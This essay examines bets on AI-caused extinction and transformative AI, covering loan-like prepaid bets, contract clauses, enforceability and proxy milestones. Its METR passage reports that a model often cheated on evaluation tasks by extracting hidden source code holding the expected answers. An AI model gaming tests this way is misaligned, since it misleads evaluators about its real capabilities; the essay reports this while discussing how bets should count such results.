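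Lenders also seldom lend much more than a borrower's income or collateral will cover, and few would make a large unsecured loan with most of the money due in fifteen years. A reader of *Betting on bad futures* noted that telling lenders about an expected apocalypse would only make them warier.

A borrower also has a duty to repay. Mowshowitz asks what someone who borrows until 2033 intends to do if the world is still there. If she means to repay, she has to prepare now and give up much of the extra spending. She could plan to default, but Colbourn said that with a bet, only an "immoral sociopath" who did not care about public disapproval would gain from doing that.

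Even for an honest borrower with good credit, the hardship of repaying a loan may outweigh the pleasure of spending it. Suppose she has $50,000 a year to live on and borrows $100,000 at 7%. She spends it over five years, owes $197,000 after ten, and repays that over the next ten years without further interest. Counting only dollars, and ignoring any return on savings, she gains if her credence in extinction before repayments start is above 49%. But she lives on $70,000 a year while spending the loan and about $30,000 a year while repaying it. If each doubling of her spending adds the same amount to her wellbeing, her credence must be above about 66% for her to gain.

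She may not enjoy the extra spending for long either. Mowshowitz thinks that living as if there were no tomorrow is fun for a week or a month, but then feels empty. According to *You can't really bet on doom*, a fatal diagnosis moderately affects donations, investment and how fast people run down their savings, but otherwise changes non-medical economic behaviour surprisingly little. These people have reason to believe that they are dying, so a lack of extravagance is weak evidence that someone doesn't expect to die soon. The comparison is imperfect, however, because a dying person may be too ill to travel and may want to leave money to children who will outlive her.

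Someone trying to prevent the catastrophe has further reasons to stay out of debt. Officials and funders could trust her less if she is visibly reckless with money. Mowshowitz also expects that cash could become extremely valuable during rapid change, and someone who has already borrowed to the limit would have none.

Some people act on their expectations by saving less. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *No one in my org puts money in their pension*, one participant regretted every pension contribution after seeing the AI models Gemini 1.5 and Sora. Mowshowitz recalls that staff at the RAND Corporation, who planned for nuclear war, did not pay into their retirement accounts because they did not expect to need them. Saving less gives a person more to spend now and less later, as borrowing does, but needs no lender. Caplan's test misses such people. Someone who expects disaster may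 also keep saving, since American savers can usually empty a retirement account within about a week for a 10% penalty plus tax, and after some years the tax advantages can exceed the penalty.

Choices between money prizes are much easier to interpret than decisions about a loan, because participants don't need good credit and have nothing to repay. In *The economics of faith* (2016), Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues worked with members of a religious group who expected the world to end on 21 May 2011, and varied the prizes payable before and after that date. The results suggested extreme and sincere beliefs that did not respond to changes in the prizes. Marginal Revolution's *The demand for religious beliefs and the economics of faith* (2016) concluded that such groups "really mean it", at least in an experiment. But this group was nearly certain of a fixed date, so the result is weak evidence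 of how someone with a 30% credence in extinction by 2040 would choose.

### What the odds reveal

Sumner suggested an answer to his own question about the 2017 bet: perhaps the money didn't matter, and two prominent intellectuals wanted to go on record in a way that people would notice. The terms support this reading, because they required Caplan's announcement to mention Yudkowsky's plan to use Caplan's winning record to save the world.

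Yudkowsky cautioned that his side of the bet did not necessarily express a strong view, but he allowed that people might draw conclusions from the fact that survival until 2030 had seemed like the most he could reasonably ask of Caplan's supposed luck. That remark, unlike the two-for-one repayment, suggests real pessimism.

Several readers objected when Colbourn used a bet for publicity. One thought it slightly bad to make a bet that loses money on average, present it as a judgement about the facts, and hope that the attention makes up for the loss. He cited a more extreme case, Balaji Srinivasan's bet that Bitcoin would reach $1 million within 90 days, which Srinivasan conceded in 2023. Another reader agreed that such signalling makes bets less useful as evidence of what people believe.

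Colbourn denied that he expected to lose money, citing his even chance of never having to repay and the high returns he expected on his investments. Both points help explain why he wanted cash in 2024, but not why he wanted it on Grilo's terms, because he could have made the same investments with a cheaper loan and had the same chance of never repaying it.

The rate on the best loan available to the yes side therefore helps an observer interpret the odds. If the bet is cheaper than that loan, the yes side may accept it just to borrow money, even if she thinks extinction is very unlikely. If the bet is more expensive, either she has run out of cheaper credit or she is paying for something other than credit.

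Colbourn's bet was probably more expensive than a crypto loan. With inflation at 2.5%, it will cost him about €7,700 more in 2028 than a loan at a steady 10% would. In return for the extra cost, he got an audience and protection against margin calls and rising interest rates, but we can't infer from the odds how much he would have paid for each.

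## Writing the terms and making repayment credible

Two private bettors have to arrange for themselves the protections a bank routinely has when it lends money: a contract, a check on the borrower's income and the ability to go to court if she stops paying. Most of the terms of the 2017 bet, which Yudkowsky drafted and Caplan published in full, concern what would count as the end of the world. The 2024 terms in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* mostly concern who pays whom, and when.

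| Clause | Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Condition for repayment | AI outside human control has not ended the world before 1 January 2030 | Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027 |
| Inflation index | US consumer prices, or an agreed substitute | US consumer prices, with no substitute |
| If the no side dies | His heirs collect | The charity he last named collects |
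| If the yes side dies | The main heir pays, if he or she inherited more than $200 | The heirs pay |
| Judge | A third party both accept | None |
| Date of repayment | None after the deadline | January 2028 |

### What counts as the end

Caplan wins if any humans who have not become computer programs are still living on the Earth's surface, whatever has happened to the rest of the universe. Yudkowsky wins only if no such humans remain there and AI outside human control has diverted most of humanity's potential future resources in space to things of little human value. Yudkowsky explained that he cares about those resources, while Caplan presumably cares about whether people are still walking around.

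This makes it a bet on extinction rather than an AI takeover. If an AI seized every government and power station but kept a few thousand people on a reserve, Caplan would win, though Yudkowsky might have no way to pay him. Mark Bahner pointed out under Caplan's post that even a nuclear war started by machines would not count as the end of the world in this sense. Yudkowsky would also lose if everyone had moved happily into computers under a benevolent AI, because the resources would be serving human ends.

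Another clause bars the loser from refusing to pay on grounds that no judge could check. If people seem to be alive as usual and nobody knows of any powerful AI, the bet treats the world as not having ended, even if someone claims that we live in a simulation or that an AI is deceiving us.

Grilo's condition is simpler because it depends only on whether anyone who owes the money is alive. But if Colbourn and all his heirs died in an ordinary accident, the literal wording would cancel the debt even though humanity had survived. A clause making Colbourn's estate liable would prevent this.

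Colbourn used a different test in 2025, when another donor gave $5,000 to PauseAI US. Colbourn promised to pay the donor $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, adjusted for inflation, if more than one billion biological humans were alive on each date. Colbourn therefore also wins if a catastrophe kills most people but not everyone. The donor gives up little by accepting this, since he would struggle to collect a debt after more than seven billion deaths.

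The 2017 contract also specifies the cause. Yudkowsky wins if someone builds a powerful AI and turns it loose, but Caplan wins if a person deliberately uses an AI they control to end the world. Since nobody could collect in either case, a bet on extinction can leave out the cause. With a threshold of one billion people, the cause matters more, because the survivors could argue for years about whether an AI, a government or a virus was responsible.

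### Inflation, heirs and the judge

Yudkowsky worried that the US government might retire or change the consumer price index, or that it might go "totally bogus under the Trump administration". If so, he and Caplan would agree on another index or ask a third party to decide. He also stated that the adjustment was meant to pay Caplan back twice his stake without making the sum "ludicrously small or large". Stating the purpose helps a future judge deal with problems neither man foresaw.

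Grilo gave an exact formula instead. Colbourn owes €20,000 multiplied by the index for December 2027 and divided by the index for April 2024. This leaves less to argue about, but it adjusts a debt in euros for price rises in the United States. If American prices rise by 15% and European prices by 10%, Colbourn will owe €23,000, although €22,000 would preserve the money's buying power in Europe. The timing is also tight, because the December figure normally comes out in mid-January and he has to pay that month.

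The 2017 clause on heirs has a small flaw. Yudkowsky's main heir must pay if they inherit more than $200, but at 2% inflation the debt will be about $259. An heir who received $210 would owe more than they inherited. A better clause would make the estate pay, up to the value of its assets.

The 2017 contract also lets either man block a decision by rejecting every proposed judge. The bettors could avoid this by naming a judge and a substitute at the start. Grilo and Colbourn need a judge less, since it is easy to check whether Colbourn is alive.

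Every such contract should give a date for repayment, as Grilo's does. Yudkowsky's specifies when he will have lost the bet, but not how soon afterwards he must pay. It did protect him at the start, because he owed nothing unless Caplan's $100 arrived before 1 February 2017.

### If humanity survives in abundance

Under both contracts, the yes side must repay whether the outcome is wonderful or ordinary. When Yudkowsky discussed such bets in 2007, he wanted a clause that would cancel the debt after a "Friendly" intelligence explosion (a rapid rise of superhuman AI that leaves humanity better off), even if markets still worked. He hoped to learn from the price when people expected everything to change, for better or worse. A reader asked why he would worry about repaying a debt after such a good outcome.

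A clause cancelling the debt in a future of abundance would save the yes side little if everyone were rich, but it could raise the repayment the no side requires. Suppose the no side pays $10,000 and needs $12,000 back to match an index fund. He thinks that if humanity survives, there is a 25% chance of abundance. With the clause, he collects in only three quarters of the futures where humanity survives, so he needs a promise of $16,000. If money would be useless in abundance, the clause takes nothing of value from him and he can still accept $12,000. The two bettors would have to agree on the future value of money as well as on the risk. They would also need someone to judge whether an outcome was good enough to cancel the debt.

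Abundance creates a problem for the inflation clause too. If AI cut all the prices in the index by 90%, Yudkowsky would owe Caplan $20, which would buy what $200 bought in 2017. The judge would have to decide whether that payment was ludicrously small.

### Why security can cancel the benefit

Clear terms are not much use if the yes side has no money left for repayment. Requiring the yes side to set that money aside addresses this, but it can remove their reason for betting.

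Suppose she has $20,000 in savings. She receives $10,000 and will owe $20,000 if humanity survives. For simplicity, the table ignores interest and any later earnings.

| Arrangement | What she can spend before the date | What the no side is sure to receive if humanity survives |
|---|---|---|
| No bet | $20,000 | No bet to repay |
| She locks up $20,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| She locks up $10,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
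| She locks up nothing | $30,000 | Nothing |

If she locks up the full repayment in cash, she has $10,000 less to spend than if she had never bet, so she is worse off even if the world ends by the repayment date. If she locks up nothing, she can spend $30,000, but she may then reach that date owing $20,000 with no money left. The bet gives her more to spend only if she locks up less than she received.

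Interest reduces the amount the person paid upfront has to set aside, but that amount can still be everything they received. Grilo needed 60% of the promised €20,000, or about €12,000, to match his stock fund. To secure that much, Colbourn would have had to put the whole €10,000 he received into the same fund. So if Grilo took no more risk than with his own investments, Colbourn would have had no extra money to spend.

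Grilo put his expected gain at $8,720, allowing for a 10% shortfall. He compared the repayment with his original €10,000, but he could have had €12,000 from the fund. Compared with the fund, his expected gain is about $6,600.

A commenter on Grilo's post argued that such a bet cannot help people on the yes side unless they plan to spend all their money before they would owe it back. The commenter thought people pay too much attention to how much money a bettor holds and too little to how much she gets to spend. A bettor who leaves the $10,000 in the bank until everyone dies gains nothing from it.

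Colbourn replied that he gave humanity about even odds of lasting more than five years, so he planned to keep about half of his money beyond then anyway. He could pledge that half without cutting his spending. For example, someone with $40,000 might keep $20,000 and spend the rest. If he pledges the $20,000, the bet lets him spend $30,000 before the date instead of $20,000.

This answers the objection about locking up money, but if humanity survives, the reserve goes to the creditor and the bettor has nothing left for the years he was saving for. To have $20,000 left after repaying, he would need to set aside the full $40,000 and could spend only the $10,000 he received. Colbourn's plan therefore makes sense only if he is willing to be poorer in a future he considers as likely as not, or if his other investments do well.

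### What can make repayment more likely

Colbourn's preferred safeguard was his public reputation, which he said he valued more than the sums he was betting. Sasha, a commenter, doubted that this would be enough. Someone who expects the world to end within four years may care little about a bad name, and someone who thinks the money could prevent extinction may feel justified in spending it all. But repayment comes due only if humanity survives, and a bettor who defaulted would then have to live with a bad name for decades. Expecting extinction therefore gives the bettor little reason to refuse to pay a debt they can afford. It does give them a reason to spend the money beforehand, and reputation cannot help much if they have nothing left.

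Grilo expected AI risk to look much the same in 2027 as in 2024, so he thought Colbourn was unlikely to spend the repayment on reducing that risk instead. If AI looks far more dangerous by 2027, Colbourn will have a stronger reason to spend all his money on campaigning. Sam, a reader of Caplan's 2017 post, similarly expected that Caplan would have to reassess Yudkowsky's creditworthiness as the dangers of AI became clearer.

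A house is better security than cash, because its owner can keep using it. As a reader of Econlib pointed out, someone who mortgages her home has both the house and the money. Colbourn could have offered his rental house in Manchester. This would have required a charge, a creditor's legal claim on a property. The legal work makes little sense for a bet of $250 but might for one of $250,000. A forum commenter warned that other creditors could be repaid first, and that many places make it hard to force the sale of someone's main home. In that case, the no side might have to wait until the owner chose to sell.

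With escrow, a neutral third party holds the money until the date. Both sides need to trust the escrow holder, and the yes side cannot spend the deposit. Colbourn also objected that he preferred to keep his wealth in cryptocurrency.

A smart contract, a program that holds cryptocurrency and pays it out by fixed rules, could replace the escrow holder. But the deposit must still cover the debt if the currency crashes. If the currency might lose 60% of its value, the yes bettor must lock up $50,000 to secure a $20,000 debt. She gets any surplus back at the end, as Colbourn pointed out, but she can't use it until then. For someone who receives only $10,000, this is even worse than locking up cash.

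Repayment from later earnings avoids this cost. Someone who owes $20,000 could spend everything before the date and then pay about $833 a month for two years. Sasha thought this made more sense than investing money to repay the debt, but the no side has to trust the debtor for longer. The debtor's income may also be least secure if she was partly right about AI, because if AI takes many jobs but kills nobody, she would still owe the money and might have no wages.

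Another proposal on the forum was to give the loser a year after the deadline to find the money. A sceptic asked how this differed from setting the deadline a year later, and the proposer answered that the bet would still be decided on the original date. For extinction bets, the sceptic was right about the money, since nobody pays if humanity dies during the extra year. On Grilo's terms, the extra year would cut the return from about 21% a year to about 16%. The yes bettor would know that she had lost and could start saving, but a later deadline with monthly instalments would do the same.

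Instalments before the final date can also help. Under the 2025 arrangement, the first payment was due 18 months before the second, so the donor would learn early if the first was missed, and would already have part of the money if only the second was. But early payments, as with an ordinary loan, leave the yes side with less money to use before the catastrophe she expects.

Grilo and Colbourn routed their bet through charities. Sending Colbourn's repayment straight to an animal charity would avoid losing 10% of it to tax. Colbourn's charitable motive made Grilo more confident that he would pay, and Colbourn thought that donations made trust easier. The 2025 donor published a template for a conditional gift deed, a formal promise to donate if the condition is met, but warned that it was not designed for the greatest possible legal force. A charity may keep better records than two busy individuals,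 but it cannot collect money the debtor has already spent.

### Would a court enforce the bet?

Someone who had consulted a lawyer told Colbourn that a contract using his house as collateral would probably be unenforceable. If the concern was that English courts do not enforce bets, it is out of date. Since 1 September 2007, section 335 of the *Gambling Act 2005* has provided that a contract's connection with gambling "shall not prevent its enforcement".

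The same part of the Act, *Legality and Enforceability of Gambling Contracts* (2014 version), repealed an 1845 rule that made gaming contracts void, older rules against security for gambling debts, and an 1892 rule that made promises to repay void. Carl Rohsler, who headed the gambling team at the law firm Hammonds, noted that the new law covered money lent for gambling as well as bets.

A court could still refuse to enforce a bet for other reasons. It would need to find that the parties intended to be legally bound, but Grilo described the signatures in his post as informal, and Yudkowsky called some of his detailed terms part of a "semiformal understanding". Neither published contract specifies which country's law applies. Bettors in England could remove much of the doubt by signing a document that chooses English law and states that they intend it to be binding. To use a house as security,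 they would also have to follow the rules for mortgages.

The law is much less favourable in New York. *Illegal wagers, bets and stakes* (New York State Senate, 2014) makes it unlawful to bet on any "unknown or contingent event whatever", which plainly includes human extinction. *N.Y. General Obligations Law Section 5-411* (Public.Law, 2014) voids contracts based on such bets. Another section, listed in *Contracts Relating to Wagering; Forfeiture and Recovery of Certain Property* (New York State Senate, 2014), voids securities for money lost at gaming, so pledging a house may not help either.

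North Carolina's law, *Gaming and betting contracts void* (North Carolina General Assembly), has almost the same wording but also voids contracts to repay or secure money lent for betting. The law exempts authorised sports bets, which would not help someone betting on extinction.

Calling the contract a loan might make it easier to enforce, if it really is one. Bettors on extinction can leave out any mention of the end of the world and write that one of them lends $10,000 and the other will repay $20,000 in January 2030. The omission does not change the economics, because nobody will be able to collect if humanity is extinct, and on paper the repayment no longer depends on an uncertain event. But a court might look at the wider agreement, especially if both parties had publicly called it a bet, so the loan wording may not be enough.

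A loan also has to comply with lending law. The commenter who discussed Colbourn's house warned that a court might find that the implied interest exceeded the legal maximum or that the parties had broken mortgage lending rules. In England, where a bet can already be enforceable, calling it a loan could create these risks without making it easier to enforce.

The same solution does not work for transformative AI. Ryan's offer to Grilo required repayment only if AI could not do a software engineer's job by 2031. People would be alive to collect in either case, so the contract has to state the condition. In New York, that contract would look like a wager however the parties described it.

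Even a valid contract may not be worth enforcing. Nobody is likely to hire a lawyer to recover the $500 that Colbourn will owe Caplan in 2030. For a larger sum, the no side could win in court and still find that the debtor has no assets, or that bankruptcy has cancelled the debt.

### People who take the yes side for the wrong reasons

Anyone who doubts she will have to repay has a reason to take the yes side, whatever she thinks about extinction. In the 2007 discussion, one commenter imagined an old hedonist who expected to die within a few years and did not care about his heirs. He could take the money, spend it, and die before repayment was due. Yudkowsky answered that the contract would have to bind the bettor's estate, but this does not help if the hedonist has spent everything.

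Someone who expects to go bankrupt has a similar incentive. Suppose a person thinks extinction is impossible, but sees a 50% chance that bankruptcy will cancel her debts before January 2028. Financially, Grilo's terms are as attractive to her as to an honest, solvent person who puts the chance of extinction at 50%. They are even more attractive to a fraudster who never means to pay. This is adverse selection, in which an offer attracts the people most likely to cost the other party money.

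The no side may try to protect himself by asking for a larger repayment, but this can worsen the mix of people who accept the bet. Suppose ten people each want $10,000 for 3.67 years. Eight put the chance of extinction at 45% and will repay if they are wrong, while two will never repay. If the no side asks each for $20,000 and money earns 5% a year, the eight honest people expect to gain, because they break even at about a 40% chance of extinction. If humanity survives, he receives $160,000, well above the $120,000 he would have had by investing the money elsewhere.

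If he raises the repayment to $24,000 to cover possible defaults, the break-even probability rises to about 50% and the honest people drop out. The two who remain do not care what they promise, and he gets nothing back. He would do better to check who is borrowing than to keep raising the repayment.

The no side can check whether the yes side could have afforded to spend the money without the bet. Stein-Perlman argued that if Colbourn could not donate €10,000 of his own, Grilo should worry about whether Colbourn would have €20,000 four years later. The no side faces an awkward choice, though, because the people who can most safely promise to repay often need its money least.

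Grilo asked Colbourn how much cash he expected to have by the end of 2027, with low and high estimates. Colbourn said he rarely held much cash but expected a net worth between about $500,000 and $100 million. Even at the low end, the debt would be less than 5% of his wealth. He added that his estimate assumed "no AI-related craziness", so Grilo learned little about what Colbourn would have if AI upended the economy without killing everyone.

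## Betting on events that resolve earlier

Prepaid bets require someone to pay years in advance. Bettors can avoid this by betting on an event that is earlier or smaller than extinction or transformative AI. A good proxy event is one that the two sides disagree about and that resolves while both are alive and money is still useful.

The hard part is finding an event on which they disagree enough. Suppose Alice thinks there is an 80% chance that AI is on a fast path to transforming the economy, while Bob thinks there is a 10% chance. They consider betting on whether robots will do half of all warehouse work within three years. Both think this has a 90% chance if AI is on the fast path and a 20% chance if it is not. Their probabilities for the proxy are:

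- Alice: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76%
- Bob: 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 27%

Suppose one bettor thinks there is a 76% chance that the robots arrive, and another thinks there is a 27% chance. If they trade a contract that pays $100 if the robots arrive, both expect to gain at any price between $27 and $76. At the midpoint, $51.50, each expects to gain $24.50.

Now suppose they bet on whether an AI will pass an exam. Both think it has a 90% chance of passing on the fast path and an 80% chance otherwise. Alice's probability is 88% and Bob's is 81%, so at the midpoint each expects to gain only $3.50. They disagree about the future of AI as much as before, but the expected gain is small because the AI is likely to pass in either case.

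### The 2022 offer

In April 2022, a LessWrong post claimed there was a more than 30% chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels of capability in three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, called this strongly overstated and offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of seven events would happen by a deadline:

- An AI scores above 80% on every task in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects.
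- A company trains a single model with more than 10^30 calculations, or with $1 billion of computing at cloud prices.
- An AI scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator.
- An AI solves more than 80% of the hardest programming problems in a set called APPS, with one answer per problem.
- An AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).
- A robot washes dishes, unloads the dishwasher and stacks the dishes at close to human speed without breaking any.
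- Tesla's self-driving system makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

They offered even odds for a deadline of 1 January 2026, and 3 to 1 in their own favour for 1 January 2030. A reader called Tomás B. took the first bet at $500 a side. Nathan Helm-Burger took the second, risking $1,500 to win $500, which made sense only if he put the chance of two or more events happening by the deadline above 75%.

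The odds are a simpler explanation for the small number of takers than disbelief in short timelines, which some readers later raised as a possibility. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance of dangerous AI by 2030, and a 95% chance of at least two of the events if it arrives and 50% if it doesn't. Her probability that the yes side will win is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 63.5%, so she should refuse the 2030 bet. Another reader complained that even a certain win would earn the yes side only 33% on a stake tied up for nearly eight years, or about 3.8% a year.

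Barnett thought he would probably lose the 2030 bet. At those odds, he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even, so he and Helm-Burger could both expect the yes side to win and still think they had a good deal.

A few months later, a Google model scored about 50% on MATH, where the previous record was 6.9%. Barnett downloaded the problems and found that many required little more than putting numbers into a formula. He lowered his estimated chance of winning to 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet. On 16 March 2023 he conceded both bets, although he did not think he had strictly lost yet, and Besiroglu conceded that December. Both paid, so Helm-Burger had his winnings six years before the deadline, and he said he would spend them on equipment for AI-safety research. The early payment depended on the losers' goodwill, but a contract could require payment as soon as the second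 event happens.

In a retrospective, Barnett criticised nearly all of his own conditions. Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, the APPS tests accepted some incorrect programs, and training compute was already doubling every six months. The dishwashing robot was the only condition he still considered sound. He still expected a long wait for AI that would radically transform human life, though his median date for it had moved from about 2070 to 2047.

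The gold medal came in 2025, when the IMO's president confirmed that Google DeepMind had scored 35 out of 42, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the result was weak evidence of progress, because the five problems the AI solved were no harder than ones AI could already do. The medal was also a poor test of pessimism about AI, because someone who expects AI to kill everyone may still expect to lose a bet on an early AI gold. Yudkowsky had put the chance of one at only 16%, according to *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*.

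### The research-engineer milestone

Ryan's $50,000 offer to Grilo depended on whether AI could do a research engineer's job. This proxy was much closer to the real dispute, because such an AI could help build its own successors. Ryan said he wanted a milestone that would arrive while people could still intervene.

He specified the job as it looked in 2025, because human engineers may eventually do only the work that AI cannot. Without this condition, the yes side could never win, however much of the old job AI had taken over. He limited the milestone to software work that does not require vision, in AI development or another moderately important industry. Both credible reports from inside AI companies and tests of public systems would count as evidence.

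The terms still did not specify how much of the job AI had to do. Since Grilo also expected AI to do most of it by 2031, he and Ryan had little to bet on unless the threshold was very high. Grilo gave a much lower probability than Ryan to AI automating more than, say, 99% of the job, but a bet on that would require someone to measure the last few per cent. Ryan was not sure that working out the details was worth the time.

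The last few per cent may also be the most important. The AI-testing organisation METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In the same update, METR found continued rapid gains on tasks that a computer can mark. A model could therefore write nearly all of an engineer's code and still be poor at deciding which experiment to run. The contract should specify whether the job includes choosing experiments.

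### Grilo's offers

In *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*, Grilo (2025) offered an even bet of $10,000, adjusted for inflation, on superintelligent AI by the end of 2028. If the forecasting site Metaculus resolved its question on the subject by then, he would pay the following month; otherwise, the other party would pay him in January 2029. The question required an AI that could match the best humans at any task people could do in 2021, including sport and Nobel-level science.

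This is hardly an earlier event, and a reader objected that he would probably be dead if he won. Grilo replied that a later deadline could make up for some of this risk. If the yes side has a 60% chance of winning and an 80% chance of being paid if it wins, its expected gain is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 = 8% of the stake, or $800. With the same chance of winning, its expected gain is positive only if the chance of payment is above two thirds. Grilo accepted that no deadline would work for someone pessimistic enough about being paid.

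Another reader pointed out that the yes side could lose even if superintelligence arrives in time. An AI might reach that level in 2027 but go unrecognised until 2030, after the yes side has paid. Metaculus might also close or change the question. Suppose there is a 90% chance of recognition in time and a 95% chance that the site and the question survive. The yes side's chance of winning then falls from 60% to about 51%, and its expected gain of $800 becomes an expected loss of about $770. Grilo was willing to cancel the bet if Metaculus changed its criteria, unless both sides wanted to continue. To help the yes side, the contract would also need a substitute judge and a way to reverse the payment if later evidence showed that the AI had arrived in time.

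Grilo had more success with an economic proxy. In May 2025, he bet the forecaster David Manheim that US unemployment would average no more than 8% in 2027. Under the terms in *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$ that the unemployment rate* (Grilo, 2025), Grilo donates $2,000 to a cause of Manheim's choice if the rate is higher, and otherwise Manheim donates $1,000 to a cause of Grilo's choice. The bet favors Manheim in expectation if he thinks the chance of a higher rate is above one third, and he said the odds were close to fair by his own estimate.

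He made the bet only partly because of AI. He was also pessimistic about US economic policy and expected a growing risk of recession. He called the bet a hedge as well, since money would be worth more to him if he was right. If unemployment rises above 8%, that alone will not show whether AI caused it.

In the same discussion, Thomas Kwa suggested a proxy on which opinions differ much more. The bet would be on whether world energy use would grow by more than 25% in a single year before 2035. He put the chance above 25%, and said the median estimate was 30% among AI experts but below 1% among superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record). Grilo proposed paying $12,000 if it happened and receiving $4,000 if it did not. Kwa declined, partly because he thought financial markets would offer better odds on something so unlikely. The bet would also settle only in July 2035,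 which is probably too late for anyone worried about the next few years.

Combining several indicators can make a bet harder for the no side to win. *zeshen's shortform* quotes a wager that the no side wins only if every condition on a list holds in February 2029. For example, US unemployment must be no higher than 18%, and no official occupational category may have lost half its jobs. zeshen would have taken the no side on everything except the occupations, because some are so small that one of them could easily shrink by half. The yes side could then win a bet about the whole economy because of job losses in one small occupation.

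### How far a result should change anyone's mind

To see how a lost bet bears on the risk of extinction, suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that AI is on the fast path. She puts the risk of extinction at 20% if it is and 2% if it isn't, for a total risk of 7.4%. The table shows how the outcomes of the two proxies from the start of this section would change her estimate.

| Proxy | Risk of extinction if it happens | Risk of extinction if it does not |
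|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robots (90% on the fast path, 20% otherwise) | 13.9% | 2.9% |
| Exam (90% on the fast path, 80% otherwise) | 7.9% | 5.2% |

Barnett said the benchmarks were easier than he had realised, so losing the bet was a good reason to distrust his judgement of benchmarks but a weak reason to fear extinction.

A loss for the yes side is more reassuring if the event was a necessary step towards disaster, but many proxies aren't necessary steps. In the discussion of the 2022 offer, one reader pointed out that an AI might rule every country and still be unable to wash dishes. A missed deadline is also weak evidence about the years after it.

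Even a perfect measure of AI progress would not change the observer's 20%. If two people agree about how fast AI will advance but disagree about whether it will kill everyone, they have no reason to bet against each other on capabilities.

### When both sides can claim to have won

Suppose two people had bet on whether an AI would score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026. This benchmark tests AIs on unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

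The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even at its lowest reasoning setting. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, uses the Standard harness to compare companies on equal terms, but now reports both results.

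Press reports confused the two. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although the lower score came from the Standard harness. A contract that relied on "credible media reports" could have produced the wrong winner. This clause would have settled the matter:

> The yes side wins if, by 31 December 2026, ARC Prize publishes a score of at least 90% for one AI model on the Semi-Private set of ARC-AGI-3. The score must use the Standard harness, but any reasoning setting is allowed.

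Astra's 62.7% would have left the bet open. If the clause had instead allowed any harness that ARC Prize itself runs, the yes side would have won. Which version is better depends on whether the bettors disagree about the model alone or about what it can do with its maker's software.

METR's time horizon creates a different problem. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that a model completes half the time. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR got three results:

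| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

In a bet on whether any model would reach 24 hours, the no side could cite the first row and the yes side the other two. METR did not consider any of the figures robust. A clause for this bet could read:

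> The yes side wins if, by 31 December 2026, METR publishes a central estimate of at least 24 hours for any model's 50% time horizon on its Time Horizon 1.1 tasks, with cheating counted as failure. Estimates that METR calls unreliable do not count. If METR publishes no reliable estimate for any model released after June 2026, the bet is void.

Sol's result would not have counted under this clause. The last sentence matters because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may measure some models late or not at all. Without that sentence, the no side could win just because METR had not measured a model in time.

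The version number also matters, because METR revises its task set. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take humans at least eight hours from 14 to 31, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The next month, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the larger set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost all of it. In November, METR added longer tasks. A bettor who wants the bet to follow METR to a new set should say so in the terms, and accept that the switch may change the estimates.

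A bet on how many times the time horizon will double needs similar care. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a rise from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from internal company data that models handle much shorter tasks in messy real work than METR's chart suggests. If the bettors disagree about the economy, a bet on METR's chart may not settle their disagreement, however precise its terms.

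To prevent cheating, the 2022 terms excluded any result for which a company had trained its model on the test questions. The rule is fair, but few outsiders can inspect a company's training data. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* names Zvi Mowshowitz as judge in case the parties disagree.

### Betting on protective policy

Simon Lermen proposed that people who fear AI bet that events that would make survival more likely will happen, such as a moratorium on new data centres or an agreement between the US and China. They would then win money in the worlds where they are most likely to be alive to spend it.

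Suppose a contract that pays $100 if a moratorium passes sells for $20, and Alice agrees that the chance of this is 20%. She thinks humanity has an 80% chance of surviving with a moratorium and a 30% chance without one. If she saves $20, her chance of living to spend it is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 40%, so she expects $8 of money she can use. If she buys the contract instead, she expects 0.2 × 0.8 × $100 = $16. She could pay up to $40 for the contract and still do as well as by saving.

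She can gain without having an unusual opinion about politics. Anyone who thinks the moratorium has a 20% chance will be willing to sell to her for more than $20, even if they have no unusual opinion about extinction.

For someone who fears extinction, the bet is better than a savings account, but it beats spending the money now only if the contract costs less than $16. Alice is certainly alive today, so $20 spent now is worth the full $20 to her, compared with $16 from the contract.

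One reader replied that money may matter most after middling outcomes, such as a narrow defeat or a weak law. If an excellent policy passes, the remaining risk may be small, and if no policy comes close to passing, the cause may be hopeless. Lermen said he was mainly thinking of money for personal use, but the objection is serious for a campaigner.

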